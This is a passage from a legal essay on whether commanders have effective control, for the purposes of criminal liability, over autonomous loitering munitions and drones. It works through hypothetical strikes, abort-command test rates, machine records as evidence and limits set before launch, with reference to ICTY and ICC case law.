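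However, counting the factors makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If a general's radio breaks down, his colonels still know that he can dismiss them and his soldiers still want to be paid, so there is some reason to expect them to keep following his earlier orders. A captain's powers to give a drone new orders, check that it complies and withdraw it may all depend on a single data link, and he would lose all three if it failed. A prosecutor who can prove six or seven factors may therefore have little more evidence of control than that the data link was working.

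Buchan and Tsagourias also suggest that the ease of replacing a weapon is evidence of control. They borrow this idea from the law on leaders who commit crimes through an organisation. It makes sense there, because a leader who can replace anyone who refuses to kill can be confident that the killing will go ahead. But being able to replace a drone doesn't help a captain prevent a killing, because the captain has to stop the drone already in the air.

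The factors that don't apply to the weapon can still be evidence about the people around it. Strugar's authority to negotiate with European monitors and Dubrovnik's crisis staff helped show that he could have prevented the attack. A general with similar authority could presumably order his drone crews to stop flying. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) point out in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it matters whether the commander is supposed to control only the human operator or the weapon as well. If Spadaro is right that a machine cannot be a subordinate, all ten factors apply to the crew in the ordinary way. The weapon's technical features would still matter, because they affect what the captain and his crew could have stopped.

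The most important substitution in the table replaces obedience with tested reliability. This improves the evidence in one respect, because munitions of the same model with the same software should behave alike, whereas a court can infer little about one soldier's obedience from another's. A hundred tests of the abort command on a firing range are therefore good evidence about the munition that hit a bus, if the conditions were similar.

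Bo and colleagues discuss the theory of "normal accidents", according to which accidents are eventually inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Designers may be unable to estimate how often such a system will fail, and some faults may stay hidden until it does. A weapon that keeps learning after its release poses a further problem, because it changes after it has been tested. Some states have said they would never deploy such a weapon.

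### A battery of loitering munitions

Suppose a captain commands a battery of loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. Before each launch, his crew enters a search area of five kilometres by five and a target type, in this case mobile rocket launchers. A data link carries video to a ground station, where an operator can send an abort command that makes the munition break off its attack and crash in an empty field. One afternoon, a munition dives on a lorry with a crane on its back and kills four electricians repairing a power line.

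The captain was formally appointed to command the battery and planned the mission himself, so the first factor is satisfied. He could also give the munition orders, but only of a few kinds. He could have told a human patrol to watch for electricians in orange jackets and leave them alone, but the munition's software has no setting for this. Strugar, by contrast, could forbid attacks on particular targets, and the appeal judges considered the kind of orders a commander could give important.

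As for compliance, the munitions stayed inside the search area on every flight in the test records. They responded to the abort command in 97 of 100 tests with a clear signal, but in only 58 of 100 under jamming. The captain can pass a munition to another ground station, though this adds little. He can also leave a faulty batch in its crates and ask for an investigation. The abort command is his means of withdrawal. He has the munitions, the ground station and the codes, and no other headquarters can operate them. Money, negotiations and ideology do not affect the munition's behaviour.

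On this evidence, the captain had a good deal of control over his battery, but the list barely covers the facts that determine whether he could have saved the electricians. If the link was clear and the operator could see the men beside the lorry for twenty seconds, the abort command would very probably have worked. If a hill had blocked the signal a minute earlier, the captain could have done nothing once the dive began. Most of the ten factors would be the same in both cases, because they describe his general position rather than his situation at that moment.

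A court would have to consider this difference. Case Matrix Network's *International Criminal Law Guidelines* (2016) quote a pre-trial ruling in the Bemba case that the accused must have had control at least when the crimes were about to be committed. If the signal was blocked, the prosecutor would have to rely on what the captain did before the launch, such as choosing the search area. Whether that counts as control is a separate dispute.

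### Disobedience, misreading and acting outside the task

The captain told the munition to attack rocket launchers, and it attacked a lorry. On the face of it, this resembles the disregard of orders that the Bemba trial judges counted against control. Buchan and Tsagourias think the resemblance is misleading, and that it matters why a subordinate departed from his or its instructions. Their argument involves three kinds of departure:

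- **Disobedience.** A soldier understands an order and ignores it. For example, a gunner shells the electricians because of an old grudge, although his captain has told him to spare them.
- **Misreading.** A weapon carries out its instruction but misinterprets the scene, as when the munition's software classifies a crane as a rocket launcher.
- **Acting outside the task.** A weapon pursues a goal that nobody gave it. The munition might start attacking mobile phone masts, for instance. Buchan and Tsagourias call such a weapon "rogue".

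On their reading of the Bemba trial judgment, a commander lacks effective control over a soldier who disobeys him. But they see a weapon that misreads the scene as still carrying out its commander's order within the framework of command, even though it has processed the information differently from what he expected. They take a similar view of a weapon that selects a target nobody specifically named, if the target is of the right type, though they accept that such cases may raise questions about the degree of control. Of the two ways a machine can depart from its instructions, only going rogue puts it entirely outside the commander's control, so that command responsibility cannot arise.

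There is something to this. If a soldier honestly mistook the crane for a launcher, nobody would conclude that his captain had lost authority over him. The soldier was trying to do as he was told, and would presumably have stopped if the captain had shouted. A misreading is therefore weaker evidence against control than a refusal. (The comparison is less helpful on whether there was a crime at all, since an honest mistake by a soldier is often not a war crime.)

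But under the Čelebići test, effective control depends on whether the commander could have prevented or punished the crime. When the hill blocked the signal, the captain could not save the electricians, even though the software was, in some sense, still following his instruction. He would have been just as unable to stop the attack if the munition had stopped following it.

Conversely, suppose the munition starts attacking phone masts while the link is clear and the abort command works. The captain watches it destroy the first mast and then dive towards a second with a repair crew on it, and he does nothing. He seems to have had control, even though the munition had chosen its own goal. Soldiers who disobey can still be under their commander's control, as the Strugar case showed. The Bemba trial judges said only that disregard of orders "may indicate" a lack of control, which is weaker than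 Buchan and Tsagourias suggest.

Buchan and Tsagourias's best reply is that control is broader than the ability to stop a particular attack. They distinguish the general framework of command, including training and planning, from control in particular circumstances, and they want courts to treat the two as a whole. On this view, the captain could have guarded against the misreading by asking whether anyone had tested the software on cranes, or by keeping the munitions away from roads. Planning for a weapon that develops its own goals is much harder.

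This reply moves the captain's ability to prevent the crime from the moment of the dive to the day before, and the law may or may not allow that. It also confuses making mistakes rarer with being able to prevent a particular one. Testing the software on cranes would make such mistakes rarer, but it might not prevent the one that kills the electricians. Keeping the munition in its crate would certainly have prevented it. But if that is enough, he could have prevented a rogue attack in the same way, and the distinction between misreading and going rogue no longer affects whether he could have prevented the crime.

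The two can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose the enemy broadcasts false satellite navigation signals, and the munition hits a lorry eight kilometres outside the search area while its receiver shows it well inside. The software followed its instruction using false data, which sounds like a misreading, but the munition was also somewhere it was not permitted to be. A court that based its finding on the type of departure would have to choose between these descriptions. It would do better to ask whether the operator could have noticed the error from the video and aborted the attack.

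The reason for the departure is still useful evidence. If the munition received an abort command and failed to respond, that bears directly on whether the captain could have stopped it. But if it mistook a crane for a launcher while the abort command was working, a court can infer very little about his control from the mistake.

### Proving control from machine records

The prosecutor must prove control, and the captain's formal command of the battery is not enough. In the 2013 trial judgment against the Bosnian Croat leader Jadranko Prlić, which the Case Matrix Network quotes, the judges wrote that a court must establish both that the superior could give orders and that his subordinates followed them. This is stricter than the *Blaškić* appeal judgment, which treated obedience as one example of control. If the stricter version is right, the prosecutor must show both that the captain's console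 had an abort button and that the munitions respond to it.

Much of the evidence would come from machines. The most useful records are probably these:

- The mission file shows which area, target type and time limit the crew entered.
- Access records show who was logged in and who held the codes, and therefore whether the captain or some other headquarters could command the munition.
- Telemetry, the stream of measurements that the munition sends back, gives its position, height and speed.
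- The link record shows when the connection was working and how long signals took to arrive.
- The command log shows whether anyone sent an abort command, and whether the munition received it and responded.
- The recorded video shows what the operator could see, and when.
- Test and maintenance records show how reliably munitions with the same software responded to commands, and in what conditions.

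Logs record only what happened, which is a problem if nobody pressed the abort button, because material ability concerns what could have happened. The link record can show that an abort command would have reached the munition, but the prosecutor needs test results to show that the munition would then have broken off its dive. The test results aren't enough by themselves either, because they can't show whether the link was working that afternoon.

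If the link was clear, 97 successes in 100 tests would be strong evidence that the captain could have stopped the attack. If it was jammed, with 58 successes in 100, the court's decision is harder to predict. The court could not be sure that the command would have saved the electricians, but it might still think that a better-than-even chance of stopping the attack gave the captain some ability to prevent it. The judgments on soldiers don't set a rate of obedience that amounts to effective control. Judges couldn't measure one, so the question didn't come up in this form.

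Machine learning creates a different difficulty because, as Bo and colleagues explain, investigators may see what information went into a system and what came out, but not how it got from one to the other. This "black box" problem is serious for anyone who wants to know why the software mistook a crane for a launcher. It matters less for control, because a court can find out whether the abort command arrived and worked without understanding how the software recognises targets. That is another reason not to make control depend on whether the weapon misread the scene or went rogue, since investigators may be unable to find that out.

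Bo and colleagues also see an opportunity in digital logs and algorithms designed for auditing, which could turn the black box into a "glass box" and give investigators better evidence than they usually get from a battlefield. The United States has argued that autonomous weapons could make it easier to investigate possible violations. Portugal has gone further and said that it must always be possible to trace the use of force to the human operating the machine.

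All this depends on someone recording the data and handing it over. The captain's army will normally have the logs. According to Bo and colleagues, outside investigators depend on states being willing to share such information, unless the investigators are acting under a binding decision of the UN Security Council. Armies' own investigations have a mixed reputation. Critics complain of missing or inadequate recordings and a tendency to trust military sources over civilian ones.

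A prosecutor without the logs could still question the crew, examine the wreckage and test other munitions of the same model. He may not need to establish which munition killed the electricians. The Bemba trial judges at the International Criminal Court held that identifying the perpetrators by their unit is enough, and by analogy tracing the munition to the captain's battery should be enough. But the prosecutor cannot tell from a serial number on a piece of wing whether the link was working during the dive. If no other evidence settles that, the captain is entitled to the benefit of the doubt about whether he could have stopped the munition.

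## A machine cannot be punished: what remains of the test

In ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Momčilo Perišić* (2013), the appeal judges wrote that the ability to prevent a crime is "not necessarily a prerequisite" for proving that a commander had effective control over his troops. Perišić, a Yugoslav general, was accused over the shelling of Zagreb. The prosecutors had dropped the charge that he failed to prevent the shelling but kept the charge that he failed to punish it. He argued that they had thereby conceded his lack of control. The judges disagreed, because the duties to prevent and to punish involve different conduct at different times.

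This remark is weaker authority than it looks. It dealt with a side argument, the judges went on to acquit Perišić because control was unproven, and their footnote gives only a "cf." to an earlier passage about evidence. But the remark is consistent with the "or" in the Čelebići appeal judgment, and another judgment supports it. IRMCT's *Failure to prevent or punish*, another set of extracts from its database, includes the 2001 appeal of Kayishema and Ruzindana at the Rwanda tribunal. The judges in that appeal approved a passage requiring that the accused could prevent the crimes "or, alternatively, punish" the perpetrators, since a court "cannot demand the impossible".

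Perišić may have gained power over the gunners some months after the shelling, but the ICTY judges applied the rule that a commander is not responsible for crimes committed before he took command.

A power to punish may count as control because the prospect of punishment influences soldiers in advance, even though a commander uses the power only after a crime. Soldiers without a radio still know that they will have to answer for their actions when they get back. According to Spadaro, punishment can deter soldiers when training is not enough, but nobody can threaten a weapon with it.

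### The patrol and the drone

In the earlier example, a major's patrol is out of radio contact in the mountains. One night the soldiers fire a rocket into a clinic they know is full of patients, and he hears about it the next morning. He can still have them arrested when they return, or report them to the military prosecutor. If he does neither, he is liable for failing to punish a crime by troops under his effective control.

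Suppose a reusable drone, instead of the patrol, flies over the same ridge, loses its data link there, and fires the same kind of rocket into the same clinic. In the morning it lands at the major's base. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that an autonomous cyber weapon can be a subordinate and that its attack can count as a crime. Assume the same of the drone. The major can lock it in a hangar, rewrite its software or have it crushed. If none of this is punishment, he could neither stop the strike nor punish the drone. So he had no effective control over it during the strike, unless his decisions before the launch count, which is a separate dispute.

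*Mind the Gap* (Human Rights Watch, 2015), a report on accountability for fully autonomous weapons, makes the general argument that nobody can punish a robot, so a commander can be liable only for failing to prevent its crimes, not for failing to punish them. This argument depends on what punishment is for and whether a machine can receive it.

### Blame and deterrence

According to Human Rights Watch, criminal punishment is meant to deter future crimes and to give victims retribution, meaning a public judgment that someone wronged them. It argues that a machine could not suffer, understand a punishment or learn from one. Spadaro also counts incapacitation (making the offender unable to offend again) and rehabilitation among the aims of punishment. She thinks that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon can hardly serve any of the four.

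That goes a little too far. Crushing a drone stops it from attacking another clinic, which is incapacitation, and successfully correcting its software at least resembles rehabilitation. Human Rights Watch's claim about learning is also open to doubt. Buchan and Tsagourias describe weapons that learn by trial and error, and an engineer could presumably train such a weapon to avoid clinics by penalising it for hitting them in simulation.

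But these concessions do not turn the measures into punishment. A health authority that quarantines a traveller incapacitates him without punishing him, because it isn't blaming him for anything. Crushing the drone also incapacitates it without blaming it. Retraining changes what the drone does next time, but the prospect of retraining did not deter it on the night of the strike, because it was not weighing that risk as a soldier might weigh the risk of prison. If engineers built a weapon that did weigh such risks, the point about deterrence would weaken, but the point about blame would still hold.

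Some legal systems punish companies even though companies have no minds of their own. Zamani (2025), in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, describes a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy to treat some AI systems as capable of criminal liability in a similar way. Spadaro's discussion suggests why the comparison fails. A fine or the loss of a licence hurts the managers and others with a stake in the company. A drone has no money and no shareholders, so the army would pay any fine imposed on it. German law does not hold even companies criminally responsible, because it requires an actor who could have chosen to do right.

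International law offers little support for the proposal. The International Criminal Court can try only human beings. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, have affirmed that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

The premises hold well enough for present weapons, but what follows from them is more contested. Human Rights Watch concludes that command responsibility could arise only from a failure to prevent crimes. Spadaro goes further, arguing that a commander cannot have effective control over a weapon, even if he can stop it, because he could never punish it or refer it for trial.

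This is hard to reconcile with the "or". If one ability is enough, a colonel who can halt a borrowed company but cannot discipline it is still its superior. Spadaro could answer that the colonel lacks that power only because of how the army divided its powers, whereas nobody could punish a drone under any arrangement. That is a fair reason to doubt that the doctrine was meant for machines, but it concerns whether a drone can be a subordinate, not whether the major was able to stop it.

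### Reporting the strike

As in *Blaškić*, the power to start proceedings can substitute for the power to punish. In the 2016 trial judgment against the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, which Case Matrix Network quotes, the judges described the power to start proceedings as a power to "initiate measures leading to proceedings against the alleged perpetrators where appropriate".

The major can write a report about the drone, but no court could open proceedings against the machine. The wording of Article 28 of the Rome Statute is broader, because it refers to submitting "the matter" to the authorities and does not specify a suspect.

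Soldiers who cannot be punished offer a useful comparison. If a soldier kills civilians while severely mentally ill, his act is unlawful but may be excused. Spadaro sets out the legal scholar Chantal Meloni's view that his commander cannot then be guilty of failing to punish him. The commander can still be guilty of failing to prevent the killing, or of failing to report it, since the authorities have to decide whether the excuse is valid. Buchan and Tsagourias use cases like this to support applying the doctrine to machines. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional, while a machine never has a guilty mind.

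The comparison does show that a duty to report can outlast the possibility of punishment. But the authorities who receive the soldier's file have a decision to make about him, while in the drone's case they may need to find out whether a person misused it or tampered with it. If the report might lead to such a person, it deals with the past strike, and the major's power to start proceedings is a power over people. If the records soon show that nobody did anything wrong, he has in effect filed a fault report, whose value lies in preventing the next strike.

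### Grounding the weapon and correcting its software

Buchan and Tsagourias regard patching as the least a commander must do when a design flaw has led a cyber weapon to commit a crime. He may have to refer the flaw to the programmers or to the military cyber authorities. If they can't correct it at once, he should withdraw the weapon until it is safe to use again.

This is sensible advice, but all of it concerns the next strike. Their discussion of a new commander who inherits a faulty weapon suggests this. They think he should reassess the weapon, reprogram it or take it out of service, even though its crimes happened under his predecessor. If he knows about those crimes, does nothing and uses the weapon again, they say he breaches the duty to prevent *further* crimes.

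The equivalent of grounding a drone is suspending a soldier. The Bemba trial judgment lists suspending or redeploying violent subordinates among the steps a commander may have to take to prevent crimes. A suspension can also punish a soldier for what he or she did, but commanders don't ground drones as a penalty.

The difference is easiest to see with a loitering munition, which destroys itself when it strikes. A commander can then ground only the rest of the batch, and those munitions have not hit anyone. Correcting the software can even make it harder to deal with a past strike, if a technician overwrites the version investigators need to examine.

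Recalling the weapon is different because a commander can do it before the rocket is fired, which makes it ordinary prevention. It depends on a link that the major did not have.

### What "repress" adds

Buchan and Tsagourias also infer from the wording of Article 28 of the Rome Statute that a commander's duty covers any measure that can repress criminal activity, including measures that suit machines. The statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals refer to punishing the perpetrators, but Article 28 requires a commander to "prevent or repress" the crimes. The Bemba trial judges defined "repress" with dictionary terms such as "put down", "subdue" and "restrain".

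"Repress" can mean more than "punish". Suppose the drone has six rockets and the link comes back after it fires the first. If the major shuts it down, he has repressed a crime in progress, even though he hasn't punished anything. He has also prevented the other five rockets from hitting the clinic, so judges can address the same act without relying on the word "repress". According to an extract from the *Popović* appeal that IRMCT includes, a commander must still prevent the crimes that can be prevented, even if others are substantially beyond his reach.

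The wide reading matters only once the attack is over. By then there is nothing left to subdue or restrain, and a later patch does not restrain what a drone has already done. The part of the duty that concerns a past crime is punishment. McDermott, in a commentary on the Bemba trial judgment, notes that the judges understood "repress" to include a duty to punish the perpetrators.

The wide reading would also give nearly every commander effective control over nearly every strike. If the ability to ground or patch a weapon afterwards were enough, anyone who gets his drone back would qualify, because he can lock it up. The test would no longer separate commanders who had power over the crime from those who had none. The ability to punish soldiers does separate them, since most officers cannot have another unit's soldiers arrested.

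Buchan and Tsagourias have a stronger argument if they mean only that a commander who *already* had effective control must patch or ground the weapon afterwards. That claim is about his duties and can be right even if the power to patch does not prove control.

### What prosecutors lose

The legal test has not changed, but when a machine commits the act, prosecutors can satisfy the test only by proving failure to prevent, because a machine cannot be punished. In the Perišić case, prosecutors could choose to proceed on failure to punish alone, which would have been impossible if the gunners had been machines.

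They would also have needed different evidence of what the commander knew. It is enough that the major heard about the patrol's actions at the clinic the next morning and did nothing, but news of a drone strike that arrives in the morning is too late to make him responsible for that strike, though it puts him on notice for the next. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that a system acting at machine speed may give its commander no warning before the harm occurs, and concludes that command responsibility "deepens rather than resolves" the lack of accountability. The paper addresses notice rather than punishment, but the two problems compound each other. A prosecutor who cannot rely on failure to punish needs proof that the commander had knowledge before the strike, and such weapons tend not to leave that proof.

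Human Rights Watch is also pessimistic about the remaining route. It calls prevention difficult and punishment impossible, and expects judges who know little about robotics to hesitate to reject a commander's claim that he could not have foreseen what the weapon would do. Zamani thinks it nearly impossible to show effective control over a weapon that works without human input once activated, but he bases this on the lack of human involvement, not on the impossibility of punishing the machine.

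These conclusions do not extend to every autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch excludes from its argument any weapon whose operator can effectively review and veto particular strikes. If the major had been watching a clear video feed and had a working abort button, the prosecutor could have proved control through the major's ability to prevent the crime, and would have had little need to prove it through an ability to punish.

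It's also not obvious that the major with the drone ought to be convicted. Spadaro quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who considers it unjust to hold commanders criminally liable for actions of a weapon that they can "neither predict nor punish". The major with the patrol did something wrong the morning after the attack, when he let murderers go free, but the major with the drone had nobody to punish. Acquitting him would leave the patients' families with nobody to blame. That is a loss, and the one that most concerns Human Rights Watch, but convicting him for a strike he could not stop would be a poor remedy.

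### People who can still be punished

The usual reply to this is that people are still involved in using these weapons. They load a drone's target list, choose its route and maintain its software. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a response to the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, criticises treating military AI as a single automated weapon when many states are combining humans and machines in teams. Where they do, there will often be people to investigate.

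Suppose a technician under the major's command had put the clinic on the target list because he wanted the patients dead, and the major finds this in the mission file the next morning. The major can have the technician arrested, so he is in the same position as the major with the patrol, and it no longer matters that the drone was out of contact. Spadaro quotes Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, who similarly holds that a commander is responsible if he later learns that someone used the system to commit a war crime and does nothing to hold them accountable.

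In April 2026, the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons called on states to operate them under a responsible chain of command and control, and to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its own mission, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). If states did this, investigators could more often trace a bad target list to the person who entered it. The call does not itself make anyone criminally liable.

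The reply works well for deliberate misuse but much less well for carelessness, which is likely to be the more common problem. Suppose the technician was tired and loaded last year's map, on which the clinic was still a barracks. The major has effective control over him and can discipline him for neglecting his duties. But the technician neither intended to attack a clinic nor knew that he was doing so, and in general the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. On Spadaro's view, no human subordinate has then committed a crime for the major to punish, so the prosecutor would lose the case even though the major's control over the technician is easy to prove.

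## Whether limits set before launch count as control

Since a machine cannot be punished, the prosecutor has to prove that the commander could have prevented the strike. But he may have been able to do so only before launch. Suppose a captain launches a loitering munition that has no data link. He chooses beforehand where it will search, for how long and for what, but he cannot redirect it or call it off during the eleven minutes before it destroys an ambulance.

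If, as assumed earlier, a machine can be a subordinate and its attack can count as a crime, whether the captain had effective control depends on the moment at which control is judged and on whether his choices before launch still count as control when the munition dives.

### When the ability must exist

In the decision that sent Bemba to trial, the pre-trial judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC 2009) said that a prosecutor must prove effective control and also specify when it existed. They held that the accused must have had it "at least when the crimes were about to be committed" (para. 419). They relied on Article 28's reference to a failure to exercise control properly, which suggests that the commander already had control before the crimes.

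The ICC judges knew of two earlier approaches to when a superior must have control. The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals required it at the time of the crime. A minority of the Yugoslavia tribunal's judges, and later a trial chamber of the Special Court for Sierra Leone, required it when the superior failed to use his powers to prevent or punish. The ICC judges stayed close to the majority, although their phrase "about to be" moves the relevant time to slightly before the crime.

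The majority's approach goes back to the ICTY's *Decision on Interlocutory Appeal Challenging Jurisdiction in Relation to Command Responsibility* (2003). Amir Kubura became acting commander of a Bosnian army brigade on 1 April 1993. Among other things, prosecutors charged him with failing, after he took over, to punish those who had carried out killings at Dusina on 26 January. By three votes to two, the appeal judges held that he could not be liable for crimes committed before he took command. They found no state practice to support such liability, and wrote that the duties to prevent and to punish are each "coterminous with the commander's tenure".

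These decisions establish that a person's command must overlap with the crime, but not that he must be able to intervene at the minute it happens. Kubura's defence was that he had not yet been in command, so the judges were not considering a commander who keeps his post but loses contact for a quarter of an hour. A general who is asleep when his troops burn down a village still has effective control over them. His inability to intervene at that moment rarely matters, because soldiers remember his orders and know he can punish them. It is less obvious what control the captain keeps over a munition that has no data link while he waits.

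### The argument that control ends at release

The case against the captain's having control can be set out like this:

1. To have effective control, he must have been able to prevent the crime when it was happening or about to happen.
2. After the release, he could do nothing about the munition.
3. The crime happened after the release.
4. So he did not have effective control.

"About to happen" has no fixed length. If a munition can fly for only 20 minutes, a court could reasonably say that its strike is already about to happen at launch. It could hardly say this of a sea mine that lies on the seabed for two years. A court that followed the Sierra Leone judges would not have to read the phrase broadly, because it would look at the moment when the captain entered the settings and failed to use his power. The judges who disagreed about timing were mostly concerned with commanders who arrive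 after a crime, and I doubt any of them foresaw how much this approach would help a prosecutor in a case about a machine.

Both sides can cite the ICTY's 2003 decision. The judges wrote that the novelty of a situation is no objection if it reasonably falls within an established principle, but also that the accused must benefit where customary law is in doubt. Limits set before a 20-minute flight seem close enough to the established rule to count as control, but limits set before a two-year wait do not.

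The claim that the captain "could do nothing" after the release is also ambiguous. He could take no further action, because the munition had no link, but what he had done before the release could still have been affecting it.

### Limits that keep working

Wood (2026) argues that people can control a weapon through limits they set in advance, even if they cannot reach it afterwards. The article is about "meaningful human control", which is a policy standard for how much control a weapon must allow rather than a test of criminal liability, but the argument is relevant to both.

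Wood mainly compares autonomous weapons to an office thermostat. He sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it then adjusts the heating without him. It would still be under his control even if it used machine learning to work out how warm he felt and he could change the setting only early in the morning. If the room then got too cold for a visitor with a medical condition, it would be because he had forgotten about the visitor, not because he had lost control of the thermostat.

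A commander has several ways of setting such limits. Most of them appear in Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross:

- The crew can restrict the weapon to an area by entering boundaries that it checks against its own position. Fuel also limits the area, and it does not depend on software. As Wood points out, a weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away.
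- A time limit switches the weapon off after, say, an hour. The longer it flies, the more the scene can change from what the crew saw before the launch.
- A target list restricts the weapon to objects with certain features, such as their heat, weight, speed or electronic emissions. A no-strike list does the opposite, and marks places such as schools and hospitals that the weapon must leave alone.
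- A cap on strikes, or simply a small load of munitions, limits the damage. It cannot prevent the first unlawful strike, but it can prevent the sixth.
- A self-deactivation function makes the weapon stop, destroy itself or return to a set place if it malfunctions or leaves its area.

Commanders can also control the weapon's surroundings by declaring an exclusion zone for civilian ships at sea or putting up fences and warning signs on land.

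Limits set before launch work best when the commander knows the weapon's faults. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to tell a tank from a car, but can't tell a tank from a bulldozer or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or use it there only at night, when enemy tanks are still in the fields but farmers are not.

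Buchan and Tsagourias say that restrictions on a weapon's targets, area and time of operation count towards effective control in the criminal-law sense, because these restrictions make the weapon more predictable. They also say that the commander's duty to control a weapon continues after he fields it, even if its programming was appropriate. He would have no means of performing this duty for a weapon he cannot contact, and they accept that his control over such a weapon is open to question and must be proved in each case.

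The comparison with soldiers supports the view that limits set before launch can extend control past release. A general's order not to cross a river is also given in advance, and it still applies while the general is asleep. In the Strugar case, the judges treated the power to forbid attacks on particular targets as evidence of control. A boundary in a munition's software restricts attacks in much the same way, and it may be more dependable than an order if tests show that the munition stays within it.

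Limits set before launch can preserve a commander's control while he is out of contact, but not after he has left his command. Buchan and Tsagourias discuss a logic bomb, which is hidden code that does its damage when certain conditions are met. The officer who planted it may have left his post by the time it goes off. If the limits he wrote into the code were enough to give him effective control, he would still have it after he retired, which is hard to reconcile with the Kubura decision. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that his successor has the duty to stop the bomb if he learns of it and knows that it will cause a crime.

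### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a more formal way to decide in advance, called an "advance control directive". It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which a patient records what treatment he wants in case he later cannot decide. The control directive would record what an autonomous system may do when people cannot usefully supervise it because it acts too fast, it acts so slowly that they stop paying attention, or there are too many units to follow.

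The people responsible would first have to learn how the system behaves through simulations, exercises and trials. In simulation, engineers could slow down a fast system so that officers can examine each decision, and speed up a system that spends weeks crossing an ocean. The officers would then consult experts and authorise a set of future actions in a directive, without the pressure of battle. After an incident, investigators could compare what the system did with what the directive allowed. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist rather than a lawyer, presents this as a method and does not set out specific legal requirements.

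The medical comparison is limited because doctors can sensibly apply a patient's directive to an illness he did not foresee, while a munition follows only the parts of a directive that somebody has turned into settings. If the directive includes "do not attack the wounded" but the software cannot recognise them, that instruction adds nothing to the captain's material ability to protect them.

A directive could still be important evidence of which dangers the officers had considered, and therefore what they knew, and of who set the limits. If brigade headquarters fixed the boundaries and the captain could not change them, then headquarters, not the captain, was able to keep a village out of range.

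### The limits he left out

If a munition commits a crime, either one of its limits malfunctioned or its limits did not prevent that kind of crime. The limits the captain set therefore can't show that he was able to prevent this crime, but a limit that he could have set and did not can show it.

Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports an argument that superiors should be held responsible for failing to place appropriate limits on a deployment they authorised. This treats limits as measures a commander ought to take. But a commander is liable for omitting a measure only if he already had effective control, so the prosecutor must also show that the missing limit was available and would have worked.

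Evidence that a limit would have made the strike slightly less likely may help a prosecutor show causation without proving control. The ICC judges said in 2009 that, for causation, a commander's omission need only have increased the risk of the crimes, since nobody can know for certain what would have happened if he had acted. But they also said that a commander cannot fail to exercise control properly unless he had effective control in the first place.

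### "He could have declined to launch"

The strictest limit a commander can set is not to launch the munition. The captain certainly could have done that, and it would have saved the ambulance, which raises the question of why we should look for any other limit.

This argument has some support in the Bemba trial judgment, which counts the authority to send forces into battle as a sign of control.

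Treating the choice not to launch as control is a problem because everyone who fires a weapon has that choice. The rifleman could have kept his finger off the trigger, and the crew of a minelayer could have stayed in port. Spadaro similarly argues that commanders restrict every kind of weapon without becoming its superior. Wood accepts that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his rifle, though not over where the bullets land. That may be right for Wood's purposes, but the Čelebići test concerns the ability to prevent the crime, and whether there is a crime in this case depends on where the bullets land.

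Under this argument, courts would also convict too many commanders of soldiers. A colonel whose troops mutinied and killed prisoners could have left the troops in barracks. If that option gave him effective control, evidence of the mutiny would not help his defense, yet courts treat disobedience as evidence against control.

If the choice not to launch counted as control, the test would do little more than exclude people who had no say in the launch. It could no longer distinguish one launch from another. A captain with a working abort button would have the same control as a captain with no link to the weapon, because both could have chosen not to launch.

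A general's ability to order his troops into battle counts as evidence of control mainly because it shows that they obey him, so a court can infer that they would probably have obeyed an order to stop. The fact that a munition takes off when somebody presses a button is no reason to think that anybody could stop it later.

I think limits set before launch should count as control if they could have prevented the crime while still allowing the lawful attack, but the option of giving up the attack altogether should not. A captain who could have set a boundary that excluded a village but included the enemy's tanks had power over the crime itself, while one who could only have cancelled the mission had power over his own conduct. No court has drawn this distinction, and it is less clear when the only safe area is so small that the munition would find nothing to attack. It also does not excuse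 every launch, since knowingly using a force that nobody can control may be a separate fault.

### Two square kilometres and twenty minutes

Suppose the captain limits his munition to a rectangle two kilometres long and one kilometre wide, around a road junction. It may fly for 20 minutes and attack only military vehicles. In 200 test flights, munitions of this model never left their area and always switched off on time. A village lies three kilometres east of the rectangle.

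The village is safe as long as the boundary works, even if the software would mistake a tractor there for a tank. If the captain is in a hurry and instead enters a rectangle eight kilometres long that includes the village, the munition could hit the tractor and kill the family on it. If limits set before launch can ever count as control, they do in this case, because he could have prevented the deaths by entering a shorter rectangle, and the munition could still have attacked vehicles at the junction.

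Every limit works in the case of the ambulance, but the munition still destroys it. The ambulance drives into the original rectangle eleven minutes after the launch, before the time limit expires, with three wounded soldiers on board. It is armoured and has the same chassis as a troop carrier, so its weight, heat and engine noise are much the same. The software therefore classifies it as a military vehicle, and does not check for the red cross on its side.

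The captain could not have avoided this by checking the junction carefully before launch. At 60 kilometres an hour, an ambulance can cover 20 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could have been far away when he looked. A shorter time limit would have made the encounter less likely, but it would not have made the munition better at recognising ambulances.

Boulanin and colleagues conclude that target profiles are not enough on their own, because a profile consists of technical features, while the law's protection can depend on what people are doing with an object, which can change quickly. The problem is worse for weapons that attack people, since a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment. For these weapons, they think human supervision is likely to be necessary in all circumstances. For weapons that attack only objects, they accept that limits on the weapon and its surroundings might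 be sufficient in some narrow cases.

The captain's power therefore varies from one possible strike to another:

| Possible strike | Limit that could prevent it | Could the captain have prevented it through a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Family on a tractor in the village | Area | Yes |
| School bus that reaches the junction 40 minutes after launch | Time | Yes |
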